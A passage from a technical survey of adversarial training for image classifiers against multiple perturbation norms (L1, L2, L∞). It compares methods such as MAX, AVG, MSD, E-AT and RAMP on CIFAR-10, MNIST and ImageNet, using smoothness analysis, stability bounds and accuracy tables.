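The argument assumes a smooth loss, but the maximum over several attacks may not be smooth. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, with a loss of (θ − 1)² under the L1 attack and (θ + 1)² under the L∞ attack. Both losses are smooth, and so is their average, θ² + 1, whose gradient shrinks to zero at the minimum, θ = 0. The larger of the two losses has the same minimum, but its gradient jumps there from −2 to 2. If θ starts at 0.05 and the learning rate is 0.1, gradient descent on the average moves θ to 0.04 and then 0.032. Gradient descent on the maximum moves θ to −0.16 and then 0.07, and θ keeps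 crossing the minimum. This is one plausible reason the test accuracy of MAX and MSD fluctuates between epochs.

Averaging does not remove every kink, because the maximum inside a single ball can create one. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) points out that the adversarial loss is non-smooth even if the ordinary loss is smooth. Xiao and colleagues find that, in linear regression, L∞ attacks create kinks wherever a weight is zero, and L1 attacks create them wherever two weights tie in absolute value. When training on several norms, both AVG and MAX combine these kinks. MAX also adds kinks wherever the strongest attack switches from one norm to another.

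Xiao and colleagues derive their main smoothness result by assuming that the loss is strongly concave in the image, which gives each ball a single worst perturbation that moves gradually as the weights change. But the union of the balls isn't convex, so the worst perturbation can still jump from one ball to another when two norms tie, which the proof doesn't account for. A weaker result in their appendix is safer because it allows the gradient to jump by up to η, however little the weights move. η is the mean of the separate norms' values for AVG and the largest of them for MAX.

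*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) uses this kind of approximate smoothness to explain robust overfitting in training on a single attack. Every step on a shared image can now push the two networks apart by up to αη, so the same counting argument gives

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;L\alpha T\Big(\eta+\frac{2L}{n}\Big).$$

The term with η doesn't shrink as the training set grows. This suggests that more data alone may not close the gap, but that fewer or smaller steps still help. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) derives bounds that are no worse than the earlier ones and also depend on the data distribution and the starting weights.

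These upper limits don't prove that MAX overfits more than AVG, and the step-counting versions above assume a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. In the 2019 experiment, the gap between training and test union accuracy was slightly smaller for MAX (38.9 points) than for AVG (40.6 points).

### Weighting the norms by smoothness

If the norms differ in smoothness, each can have its own step size, with larger steps for the smoother ones. Suppose the smoothness constant β is 1, 2 and 6 for three norms. AVG with a common step size is safe up to 1 divided by the mean of these, or 0.33. Separate steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.17 have a mean of 0.56, so training can progress faster and stop sooner. But the updates no longer follow the gradient of the plain average, and Xiao and colleagues' bound has an extra term for this bias.

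Nobody knows β for a real network, so they estimate it from the loss. For a smooth loss that is zero at its minimum, the current loss is at most β/2 times the squared distance to that minimum. They therefore treat β as proportional to the loss, and set the step size for norm p to

$$\alpha_p=\alpha\,\frac{\bar L}{L_p},$$

where L_p is the current loss under the attack in norm p and L̄ is the mean over the norms. With losses of 1.4 for L∞, 0.9 for L2 and 1.0 for L1, the multipliers are 0.79, 1.22 and 1.10. The norm with the highest loss gets the smallest weight, the opposite of what MAX does. Since the gradient of L_p divided by L_p is the gradient of log L_p, the method in effect lowers the average logarithm of the losses. A 10% reduction counts the same in every norm.

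The estimate is rough because it assumes that every norm's loss could reach zero at the same weights, which the trade-off between norms makes unlikely. Like AVG, the method also has to run all three attacks on every batch.

On CIFAR-10, the method's accuracy averaged over the three norms was 59.2%, compared with 56.9% for AVG and 57.5% for MSD. Its union accuracy was 46.1%, which is higher than AVG's 43.3%, about the same as MAX's and 0.9 points below MSD's. On CIFAR-100, it had the highest average accuracy, 35.4%, and again a slightly lower union accuracy than MSD. So it is a better version of AVG, but it has no demonstrated advantage against an attacker who picks the norm.

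The results from Xiao and colleagues warrant some caution because they tested with PGD and the older L1 attack. Union accuracy also cannot exceed accuracy against any one attack, yet their CIFAR-10 table gives the L∞-trained network 17.2% accuracy against L1 attacks and 40.1% union accuracy. The single-norm figures in that row are multiples of 1/128, so they may come from one batch of 128 images. The figures for the multi-norm schemes don't have this pattern.

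Stochastic weight averaging, a simpler technique in the same paper, achieved gains of a similar size. It keeps a running average of the weights, in this case from epoch 60 of 100, and uses that average as the final network. It steadied the accuracy curves of all four standard schemes and raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points for AVG, 1.8 for MSD, 2.7 for MAX and 3.4 for SAT. It requires no extra attacks, so it is worth trying before changing the objective.

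### What to log during training

Four records are enough to catch most of these failures.

| Record | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and error in each norm, on training and held-out images | Error keeps falling on training images but rises on held-out ones | Memorization |
| Share of images on which each norm's attack gives the highest loss | One norm's share climbs epoch after epoch | Drift, or another attack losing strength |
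| Accuracy under PGD alone, and under PGD plus a gradient-free attack | The combined figure is several points lower | Gradient masking, or overfitting to the training attack |
| Union accuracy on held-out images | It peaks and declines, or swings between epochs | Training for too long, or updates that are too large |

MAX and AVG run every attack on every image, so they already produce the per-norm training losses and the shares. SAT runs one attack per batch, so its losses need a separate curve for each norm, and the shares require an extra check on held-out images. MSD can count how often each norm gives the highest loss at an inner step, but that count depends on the step sizes, so separate attacks on held-out images are more informative. A share near zero for L2 is normal at the usual CIFAR-10 radii.

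The gradient-based checks don't need much compute. Three attacks of 20 steps on 1,000 held-out images take about 120,000 forward and backward passes. If training uses ten-step attacks, that is roughly 11% of the passes in a SAT epoch on CIFAR-10 and 4% of those in a MAX epoch. Gradient-free attacks usually need many more forward passes, so it makes sense to run one every few epochs on a smaller sample. The pointwise attack is a good choice on MNIST. For photographs, one option is Square Attack, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, though Croce and Hein note that AutoAttack's two APGD attacks alone give accurate results on adversarially trained networks.

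If a network uses a router to send images to different internal experts, its log should include an attack on the router as well as standard attacks. In *Robust CurveMoE*, a tolerance setting controls how far an expert's accuracy in its weakest norm may fall below the best candidate's. Raising this tolerance from 2 to 10 percentage points on ImageNet-100 improved accuracy against the L∞ version of AutoAttack from 42.0% to 47.5%, but lowered it from 38.2% to 15.7% against an L∞ attack that steers images to the expert specialized in L1. With AutoAttack alone, the looser setting would have looked better.

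## Which norm each scheme favours, and how to correct the balance

A network can lose L∞ robustness quickly while it gains L1 robustness. Croce and Hein took a large L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network with 65.6% accuracy against L∞ attacks and 8.1% against L1 attacks. After three epochs of training on L1 attacks alone, the figures were 33.9% and 70.2%. Three epochs of E-AT, which draws either an L1 or an L∞ attack for each batch, gave 54.3% and 58.3%. The E-AT network was therefore robust to both attacks, but its accuracy was 11.3 points below the original network's against L∞ attacks and 11.9 points below the L1-tuned network's against L1 attacks.

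### Why L1 and L∞ robustness conflict

Such a conflict is unavoidable in the artificial task of Tramèr and Boneh, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

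Their Theorem 1, which limits average accuracy to 50%, concerns L∞ attacks of radius 2η and L1 attacks of radius 2. Taking d = 3,072, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95 gives these accuracies:

| Classifier | No attack | L∞ attack, radius 0.072 | L1 attack, radius 2 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.5 | 49.9 |
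| Always +1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

An L∞ attack of radius 0.072 can shift every weak feature to the typical value of the other class. An L1 attack would need a budget of 222 to do the same, so an L1 attack with a budget of 2 barely changes the sum of the weak features.

L2 attacks fall between these extremes. Flipping the strong feature takes an L2 perturbation of size 2, and shifting all the weak features takes one of size 2α, or 4 here, however many weak features there are. In the other norms, the size needed to shift them all depends on their number and is proportional to √d in L1 and to 1/√d in L∞.

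The theorem doesn't show that the same conflict exists for real images. Its result also depends on the radii. With an L1 budget below 1, an attacker could not change the sign of the strong feature, and the first classifier would have 95% accuracy under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh stress that distributions like this one are much simpler than real data, but they suspect that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial patterns that share some properties with these distributions.

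On CIFAR-10, the measured trade-off is far milder than the one in the theorem. Croce and Hein's SAT network averaged 47% accuracy over L1 and L∞ attacks, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. At the smaller radii used in 2019, the MAX network was 5.3 points below the L∞ specialist and 3.7 below the L1 specialist.

### Accuracy in each norm

With the usual CIFAR-10 radii, all the schemes in the 2022 comparison were weakest against L∞ attacks, but by very different margins.

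| Training | ResNet-18: L∞ | L2 | L1 | WideResNet: L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 65.3 | 50.2 |
| MSD | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 48.0 | 65.6 | 51.7 |
| E-AT | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 46.6 | 66.2 | 56.0 |
| SAT | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 45.9 | 66.7 | 55.9 |
| AVG | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 45.4 | 68.0 | 55.0 |

On the ResNet-18, L1 accuracy exceeds L∞ accuracy by 2.9 points for MAX and 4.6 for MSD, but by 11.3 for AVG and 13.3 for SAT. MAX is 2.4 points below the L∞-trained network in L∞ accuracy and 10.9 points below the L1-trained network in L1 accuracy. The corresponding gaps for SAT are more even, at 7.4 points for L∞ and 5.5 for L1.

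The networks that Maini and colleagues trained in 2020 show a less regular pattern:

| Training | CIFAR-10: L∞ | L2 | L1 | MNIST: L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 |
| MSD | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 |
| AVG | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 |

On CIFAR-10, MSD and AVG show much the same pattern as in 2022, but MAX is least robust to L1 attacks instead of L∞ attacks, probably because the L1 attack used to train it was too weak.

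On MNIST, AVG is much weaker in L1 than in the other two norms, and better testing shows that L1 is also the weakest norm for MAX and MSD. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the three networks, L1 accuracy was 22.5% for AVG, 25.6% for MAX and 51.0% for MSD. Gradient masking by thresholding filters explains much of this. A SAT network trained with a stronger L1 attack was far more even, with 62.0% accuracy in L∞, 65.7% in L2 and 61.3% in L1.

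MAX and MSD favour whichever norm gives the highest losses during training. That tends to be L∞, but it depends on the data, the radii and the strength of each attack.

### Why the weakest norm matters most

For any network,

$$\text{union accuracy}=\text{accuracy in the weakest norm}-s,$$

where s is the share of images that withstand the attack in the weakest norm but fail under another. On the 2022 ResNet-18 networks, s is only 0.3 points for SAT, 0.7 for AVG, 1.0 for MSD and 1.7 for MAX. Perfect robustness to L1 and L2 attacks would therefore raise SAT's union accuracy by just 0.3 points if its L∞ accuracy stayed the same. Nearly every image that the L1 attack breaks is already lost to the L∞ attack.

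Compared with SAT, MAX is 5.4 points less accurate against L1 attacks and 2.0 points less accurate against L2 attacks, but 5.0 points more accurate against L∞ attacks. Its union accuracy rises by only 3.6 points because more of the images that withstand the L∞ attack are broken by the L1 or L2 attack. As the accuracies for the three norms get closer, each attack breaks more images that the others don't, so further balancing raises union accuracy by less.

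Two networks with the same weakest-norm accuracy can differ in union accuracy. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned an L2-trained network for three epochs, MAX gave 42.1% L∞ accuracy and 40.0% union accuracy, while MSD gave 42.0% and 39.0% because its failures under the different norms overlapped less.

### Which attack gives the highest loss

Croce and Hein recorded which norm gave the highest loss for each image throughout MAX training on CIFAR-10. It was usually L∞, with L1 three to four times less common and L2 almost never the highest. The steps that MSD selected within its attack followed the same pattern. If we ignore the few L2 cases, MAX trained on L∞ perturbations for 75% to 80% of images and on L1 perturbations for the rest, whereas SAT and AVG weight the three norms equally.

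These shares largely explain the accuracies. The ResNet-18 results below include a version of E-AT that draws L1 and L∞ with equal probability.

| Training | L∞ share of training | L∞ accuracy | L1 share of training | L1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 0% | 22.1 | 100% | 59.5 |
| SAT | 33% | 40.7 | 33% | 54.0 |
| E-AT, equal odds | 50% | 42.7 | 50% | 53.6 |
| MAX | 75–80% | 45.7 | 20–25% | 48.6 |
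| L∞ only | 100% | 48.1 | 0% | 6.3 |

L∞ accuracy rises with the share of training spent on L∞ attacks, but with diminishing returns. The returns from L1 training diminish even faster, since a share of 20% to 25% is enough to raise L1 accuracy from 6.3% to 48.6%. When L∞ is the weakest norm, shifting some training from L1 to L∞ therefore sacrifices little L1 accuracy. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because MAX chooses the norm for each image and used a different L1 attack from SAT and E-AT.

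The dual-norm formula for attack strength may explain why L∞ comes first so often. With the usual CIFAR-10 radii, ε₁/ε∞ is 382.5, so on a linear loss the L∞ attack is stronger than the L1 attack once the gradient has at least 383 equal nonzero entries, about an eighth of the 3,072 colour values. The L1 attack is also weaker because it can't push a colour value outside the pixel range and had only ten steps in these MAX runs.

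### When L2 attacks can be left out

The L2 attack is almost never the strongest because its usual radius is below √(ε₁ε∞). Below that threshold, it can't be the strongest on a linear loss.

The geometric version of this rule, from Croce and Hein, uses the convex hull of the L1 and L∞ balls, which contains both balls and every weighted average of their points. A linear function is never higher at an average of several points than at the best of them, so attacking anywhere in the hull gains no more than the better of the L1 and L∞ attacks. An L2 ball that fits inside the hull therefore adds nothing. The largest one has the radius

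$$\varepsilon_2=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-a+a^2}},$$

where a is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. It appears because a gradient can't have half an entry. For CIFAR-10 the ratio is 382.5, and the gradient that suits the L2 attack best has 382 equal entries and one of half the size. The formula gives 0.614, almost the same as √(ε₁ε∞). (The paper prints 0.6178, which seems to be a slip.)

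We can see how well this works on real networks by comparing the L2 accuracy of E-AT, which never trains on L2 attacks, with that of SAT, which does.

| Dataset | √(ε₁ε∞) | L2 radius | E-AT, L2 accuracy | SAT, L2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞-trained ResNet-50 after fine-tuning | 2.00 | 2.0 | 41.1 | 38.8 |
| MNIST | 1.73 | 2.0 | 56.4 | 65.7 |

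E-AT loses little or nothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the L2 radius doesn't exceed the threshold. On MNIST the radius does exceed it, and the L2 attack is the strongest on a linear loss when the gradient has between 26 and 44 equal nonzero entries. E-AT is 9.3 points behind SAT on MNIST, and its union accuracy was also lower, at 50.6% against 53.9%.

However, an L2 radius above the threshold does not always lower union accuracy. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh trained CIFAR-10 networks with the usual L1 and L∞ radii and varied the L2 radius. At an L2 radius of 1.0, E-AT had 47.3% L2 accuracy, above its 41.0% L∞ accuracy, and its union accuracy was 40.3%. At 1.5, its L2 accuracy fell to 25.5% and so did its union accuracy, while MAX, which trains on L2 attacks, reached 35.6%. The threshold shows when leaving out L2 attacks is safe in the linear case, but above it the L2 accuracy has to be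 measured.

### Choosing the starting network and the radii

When a network is too weak in one norm, fine-tuning from a specialist in that norm is an easy remedy. After three epochs of fine-tuning by Croce and Hein, the ResNet-18 networks had these accuracies in L∞ and L1:

| Starting network | SAT: L∞ | SAT: L1 | MAX: L∞ | MAX: L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞-trained | 43.5 | 47.4 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
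| L2-trained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| L1-trained | 38.4 | 55.0 | 42.7 | 48.1 |

With SAT, the gap between the two norms is 3.9 points when training starts from the L∞-trained model and 16.6 when it starts from the L1-trained model. The choice between these two starting models affects L∞ accuracy as much as replacing SAT with MAX does. On ImageNet, L1 was the weakest norm after fine-tuning, and E-AT reached a slightly better union accuracy from an L2-trained ResNet-50, which already had some L1 robustness, than from L∞-trained ones.

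Which norm needs more emphasis in training depends on the radii. Jiang and Singh trained E-AT from scratch on CIFAR-10 with an L1 radius of 12, an L2 radius of 0.5 and several L∞ radii, and tested each model at the same radii used to train it.

| L∞ radius | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| 4/255 | 58.9 | 66.4 | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| 12/255 | 28.8 | 64.0 | 50.1 | 28.7 |
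| 16/255 | 18.8 | 58.7 | 47.7 | 18.7 |

The classifier is least accurate against L1 attacks when the L∞ radius is at most 4/255, and against L∞ attacks when it is at the usual 8/255 or above. Changing the radius of a norm against which the classifier is more accurate has much less effect on union accuracy. With the L∞ radius at 8/255, raising the L1 radius from 6 to 18 reduced L1 accuracy from 63.9% to 44.3%, but union accuracy only from 42.8% to 38.0%.

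One can correct a network for a fixed threat model by enlarging a radius in training and leaving it unchanged in testing. On a linear loss, raising the L∞ training radius by 10% would lower the number of equal gradient entries at which the L∞ attack starts to beat the L1 attack from 383 to 348, so MAX would select the L∞ attack more often. For AVG and SAT, a larger radius strengthens the attacks in that norm but doesn't change how often training uses them.

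The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Maini and colleagues enlarged the L1 radius for AVG on MNIST, yet L1 remained its weakest norm. Croce and Hein had more success on MNIST when they fine-tuned an L2-trained network with E-AT. They raised the L∞ radius from 0.3 to 0.33 and the L1 radius from 10 to 14, which increased the radius of the largest L2 ball inside the convex hull of the L1 and L∞ balls from about 1.7 to 2.16. After five epochs, L2 accuracy was 65.9%, as high as SAT's, and union accuracy was 56.2%. But when they trained from scratch with the larger radii, union accuracy fell, and they suspect the task had become too hard to learn.

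### Changing MSD's step sizes

Maini and colleagues found that adjusting the relative step sizes can correct a bias towards one norm in MSD, but not in MAX or AVG.

With their MNIST settings, the two kinds of selection switch to L∞ at different points. With the radii they used to train MAX, the L∞ attack is the strongest on a linear loss once the gradient has more than 44 equal nonzero entries. With their MSD step sizes, the L∞ step is the best only above 100 entries. MSD therefore takes L1 or L2 steps on many gradients for which MAX would train on an L∞ perturbation. A 10% larger L∞ step would lower the threshold from 100 to about 83.

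This may have helped the MSD network reach its higher L1 accuracy on MNIST. But MSD was also 11.7 points better than MAX in L∞, so a shift towards L1 can't be the whole explanation. The first-layer filters don't show how many points of accuracy one can move from one norm to another.

### Sampling by current error

E-AT corrects the balance automatically. Let r₁ and r∞ be the network's current error rates on training images under L1 and L∞ attacks. For the next batch, E-AT draws norm p with probability

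$$\pi_p=\frac{r_p}{r_1+r_\infty},\qquad p\in\{1,\infty\}.$$

The error rates are running averages that restart every epoch. Each batch updates the average for the attack it used, so the rule needs no extra attacks. Unlike the bandit rule in Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, which favours attacks that recently improved robustness, E-AT favours the norm with the highest error rate, whether or not training on it is making progress.

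Croce and Hein compared this rule with equal odds. The figures are union accuracies, with standard deviations over runs.

| Network | Equal odds | Odds based on error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 from scratch | 42.4 ± 0.6 | 42.4 ± 0.7 |
| ResNet-18, fine-tuned from L∞ | 42.2 ± 0.3 | 42.2 ± 0.8 |
| ResNet-18, fine-tuned from L2 | 38.9 ± 0.8 | 39.4 ± 0.7 |
| ResNet-18, fine-tuned from L1 | 39.6 ± 0.5 | 40.3 ± 0.3 |
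| WideResNet from scratch | 45.1 ± 0.7 | 46.4 ± 0.3 |
| MNIST network from scratch | 45.9 ± 4.4 | 50.6 ± 3.9 |

The clearest gain is 1.3 points on the WideResNet, where L∞ accuracy rose by 1.2 points. The gain on MNIST is larger, but results vary by about that much between runs. Most of the MNIST gain came from L2 accuracy, although neither version trains on L2 attacks.

E-AT's sampling rule has little effect because it rarely moves far from equal odds. A rough calculation can use test errors in place of training errors. The L1-trained ResNet-18 has an error of 78.0% under L∞ attacks and 39.7% under L1 attacks, so E-AT would at first draw L∞ for 66% of batches. The finished E-AT network has errors of 57.0% and 47.0%, which give a share of only 55%. By comparison, MAX uses L∞ perturbations for 75% to 80% of images. Raising both errors to the sixth power before computing the odds would increase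 the finished network's share to 76%, but this change would need testing.

Adaptive smoothness weighting instead puts less weight on the norm with the highest loss. This helps average accuracy more than union accuracy, so it can still be reasonable when average accuracy is the goal.

### Pairing the network's outputs across norms

The methods so far change how much training each norm gets. RAMP, Jiang and Singh's method, is also meant to make the network respond similarly to attacks in different norms. The first step is to train a separate network on each norm, test it against attacks in that norm, and pair the two norms with the lowest accuracies. On the usual ResNet-18, the accuracies are 48.1% for L∞, 59.5% for L1 and 68.7% for L2, so the pair is L∞ and L1.

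For each batch, RAMP then runs both attacks and picks out the images that the network still classifies correctly under the attack in norm q, the norm whose robustness it is trying to keep. When it starts from an L∞-trained network, q is L∞ and the other norm, r, is L1. If n_c images qualify, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\max}+\frac{\lambda}{n_c}\sum_{i\ \text{correct under}\ q} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_q^{(i)}\,\big\|\,p_r^{(i)}\big).$$

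The first term is the MAX loss over the two norms. In the second, p_q and p_r are the network's output probabilities for the two attacked versions of an image. With two classes, if the correct one has a probability of 0.6 under the L∞ attack and 0.3 under the L1 attack, the penalty is 0.19. It would be zero if both probabilities were 0.6. It would also fall if the probability under the L∞ attack dropped towards 0.3, so the MAX term is needed to keep both outputs accurate.

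When training from scratch, RAMP adds a second component to limit the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. In each epoch it trains one copy of the network on unaltered images and another on attacked ones, and compares the changes in their weights layer by layer. Write u_n and u_a for these changes in one layer. The layer's actual update is

$$u=\beta\,\max\big(0,\cos(u_n,u_a)\big)\,u_n+(1-\beta)\,u_a,\qquad \beta=0.5.$$

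Layers in which the two changes point in opposing directions thus take nothing from ordinary training. (The paper's appendix instead defines the first part as a true projection of u_a onto u_n, which gives the same result only if the two changes are equally long.)

The ResNet-18 trained from scratch using RAMP with λ = 5 reached 46.0% accuracy against L∞ attacks, 65.8% against L2 and 48.3% against L1, almost exactly the same balance as MAX. Its union accuracy was 44.6 ± 0.6%, and MAX's was 44.0%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. With λ = 2, RAMP matched MAX's union accuracy and was 1.7 points more accurate on unaltered images. Jiang and Singh copied the MAX figures from the 2022 paper, so small differences in setup may also contribute to the gaps.

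RAMP's gains over E-AT are larger in fine-tuning. Each network was first trained against L∞ attacks alone. In each cell, the first figure is for E-AT and the second for RAMP.

| Network | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 89.6 / 90.6 | 54.4 / 54.7 | 76.7 / 74.6 | 58.0 / 57.9 | 51.6 / 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon and colleagues) | 89.3 / 89.2 | 51.8 / 55.9 | 74.6 / 74.7 | 53.3 / 55.7 | 47.9 / 52.7 |
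| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 68.4 / 66.0 | 38.1 / 35.7 | 51.8 / 50.2 | 23.8 / 30.0 | 23.4 / 29.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 58.2 / 55.6 | 26.9 / 25.1 | 39.5 / 38.3 | 18.8 / 22.4 | 17.8 / 20.9 |

On the largest CIFAR-10 network, RAMP has nearly the same L∞ and L1 accuracy as E-AT, but its union accuracy is 1.7 points higher because its failures under different attacks fall on the same images more often. Pairing the outputs is meant to have this effect. On ImageNet, the gain comes from balancing accuracy across norms. RAMP gives up about two points of L∞ accuracy for 3.6 to 6.2 points in L1, where accuracy is lowest, and also loses more than two points on unaltered images.

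E-AT scores three to four points lower on these ImageNet networks than Croce and Hein reported, so RAMP's results are best compared with the retested figures.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from pairing, because RAMP also contains a MAX loss and E-AT doesn't. Jiang and Singh compare RAMP with MAX at two unusual sets of radii. With an L∞ radius of 2/255, union accuracy after fine-tuning was 60.1% for RAMP and 60.0% for MAX. With an L2 radius of 1.5, it was 36.9% for RAMP and 36.6% for MAX. Training from scratch gave RAMP larger leads of 2.7 and 1.5 points, but those runs also include the component that draws on ordinary training. RAMP does need less computation than MAX. On the ResNet-18, an epoch took 157 seconds with RAMP, 219 with MAX and 78 with E-AT.

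In 2026, *S2O* added another penalty to RAMP, one that discourages correlations between the network's weights. It estimates these correlations from the last layer's activations on both unaltered and attacked images. Union accuracy rose from 59.1% to 59.9% at the first of those two sets of radii and from 37.1% to 37.5% at the second. At the second set, L1 accuracy rose the most, by 1.5 points, but L2, the weakest norm, limited union accuracy and rose by only 0.4 points. The paper doesn't report how much these results vary between runs or test the combination at the usual CIFAR-10 radii.
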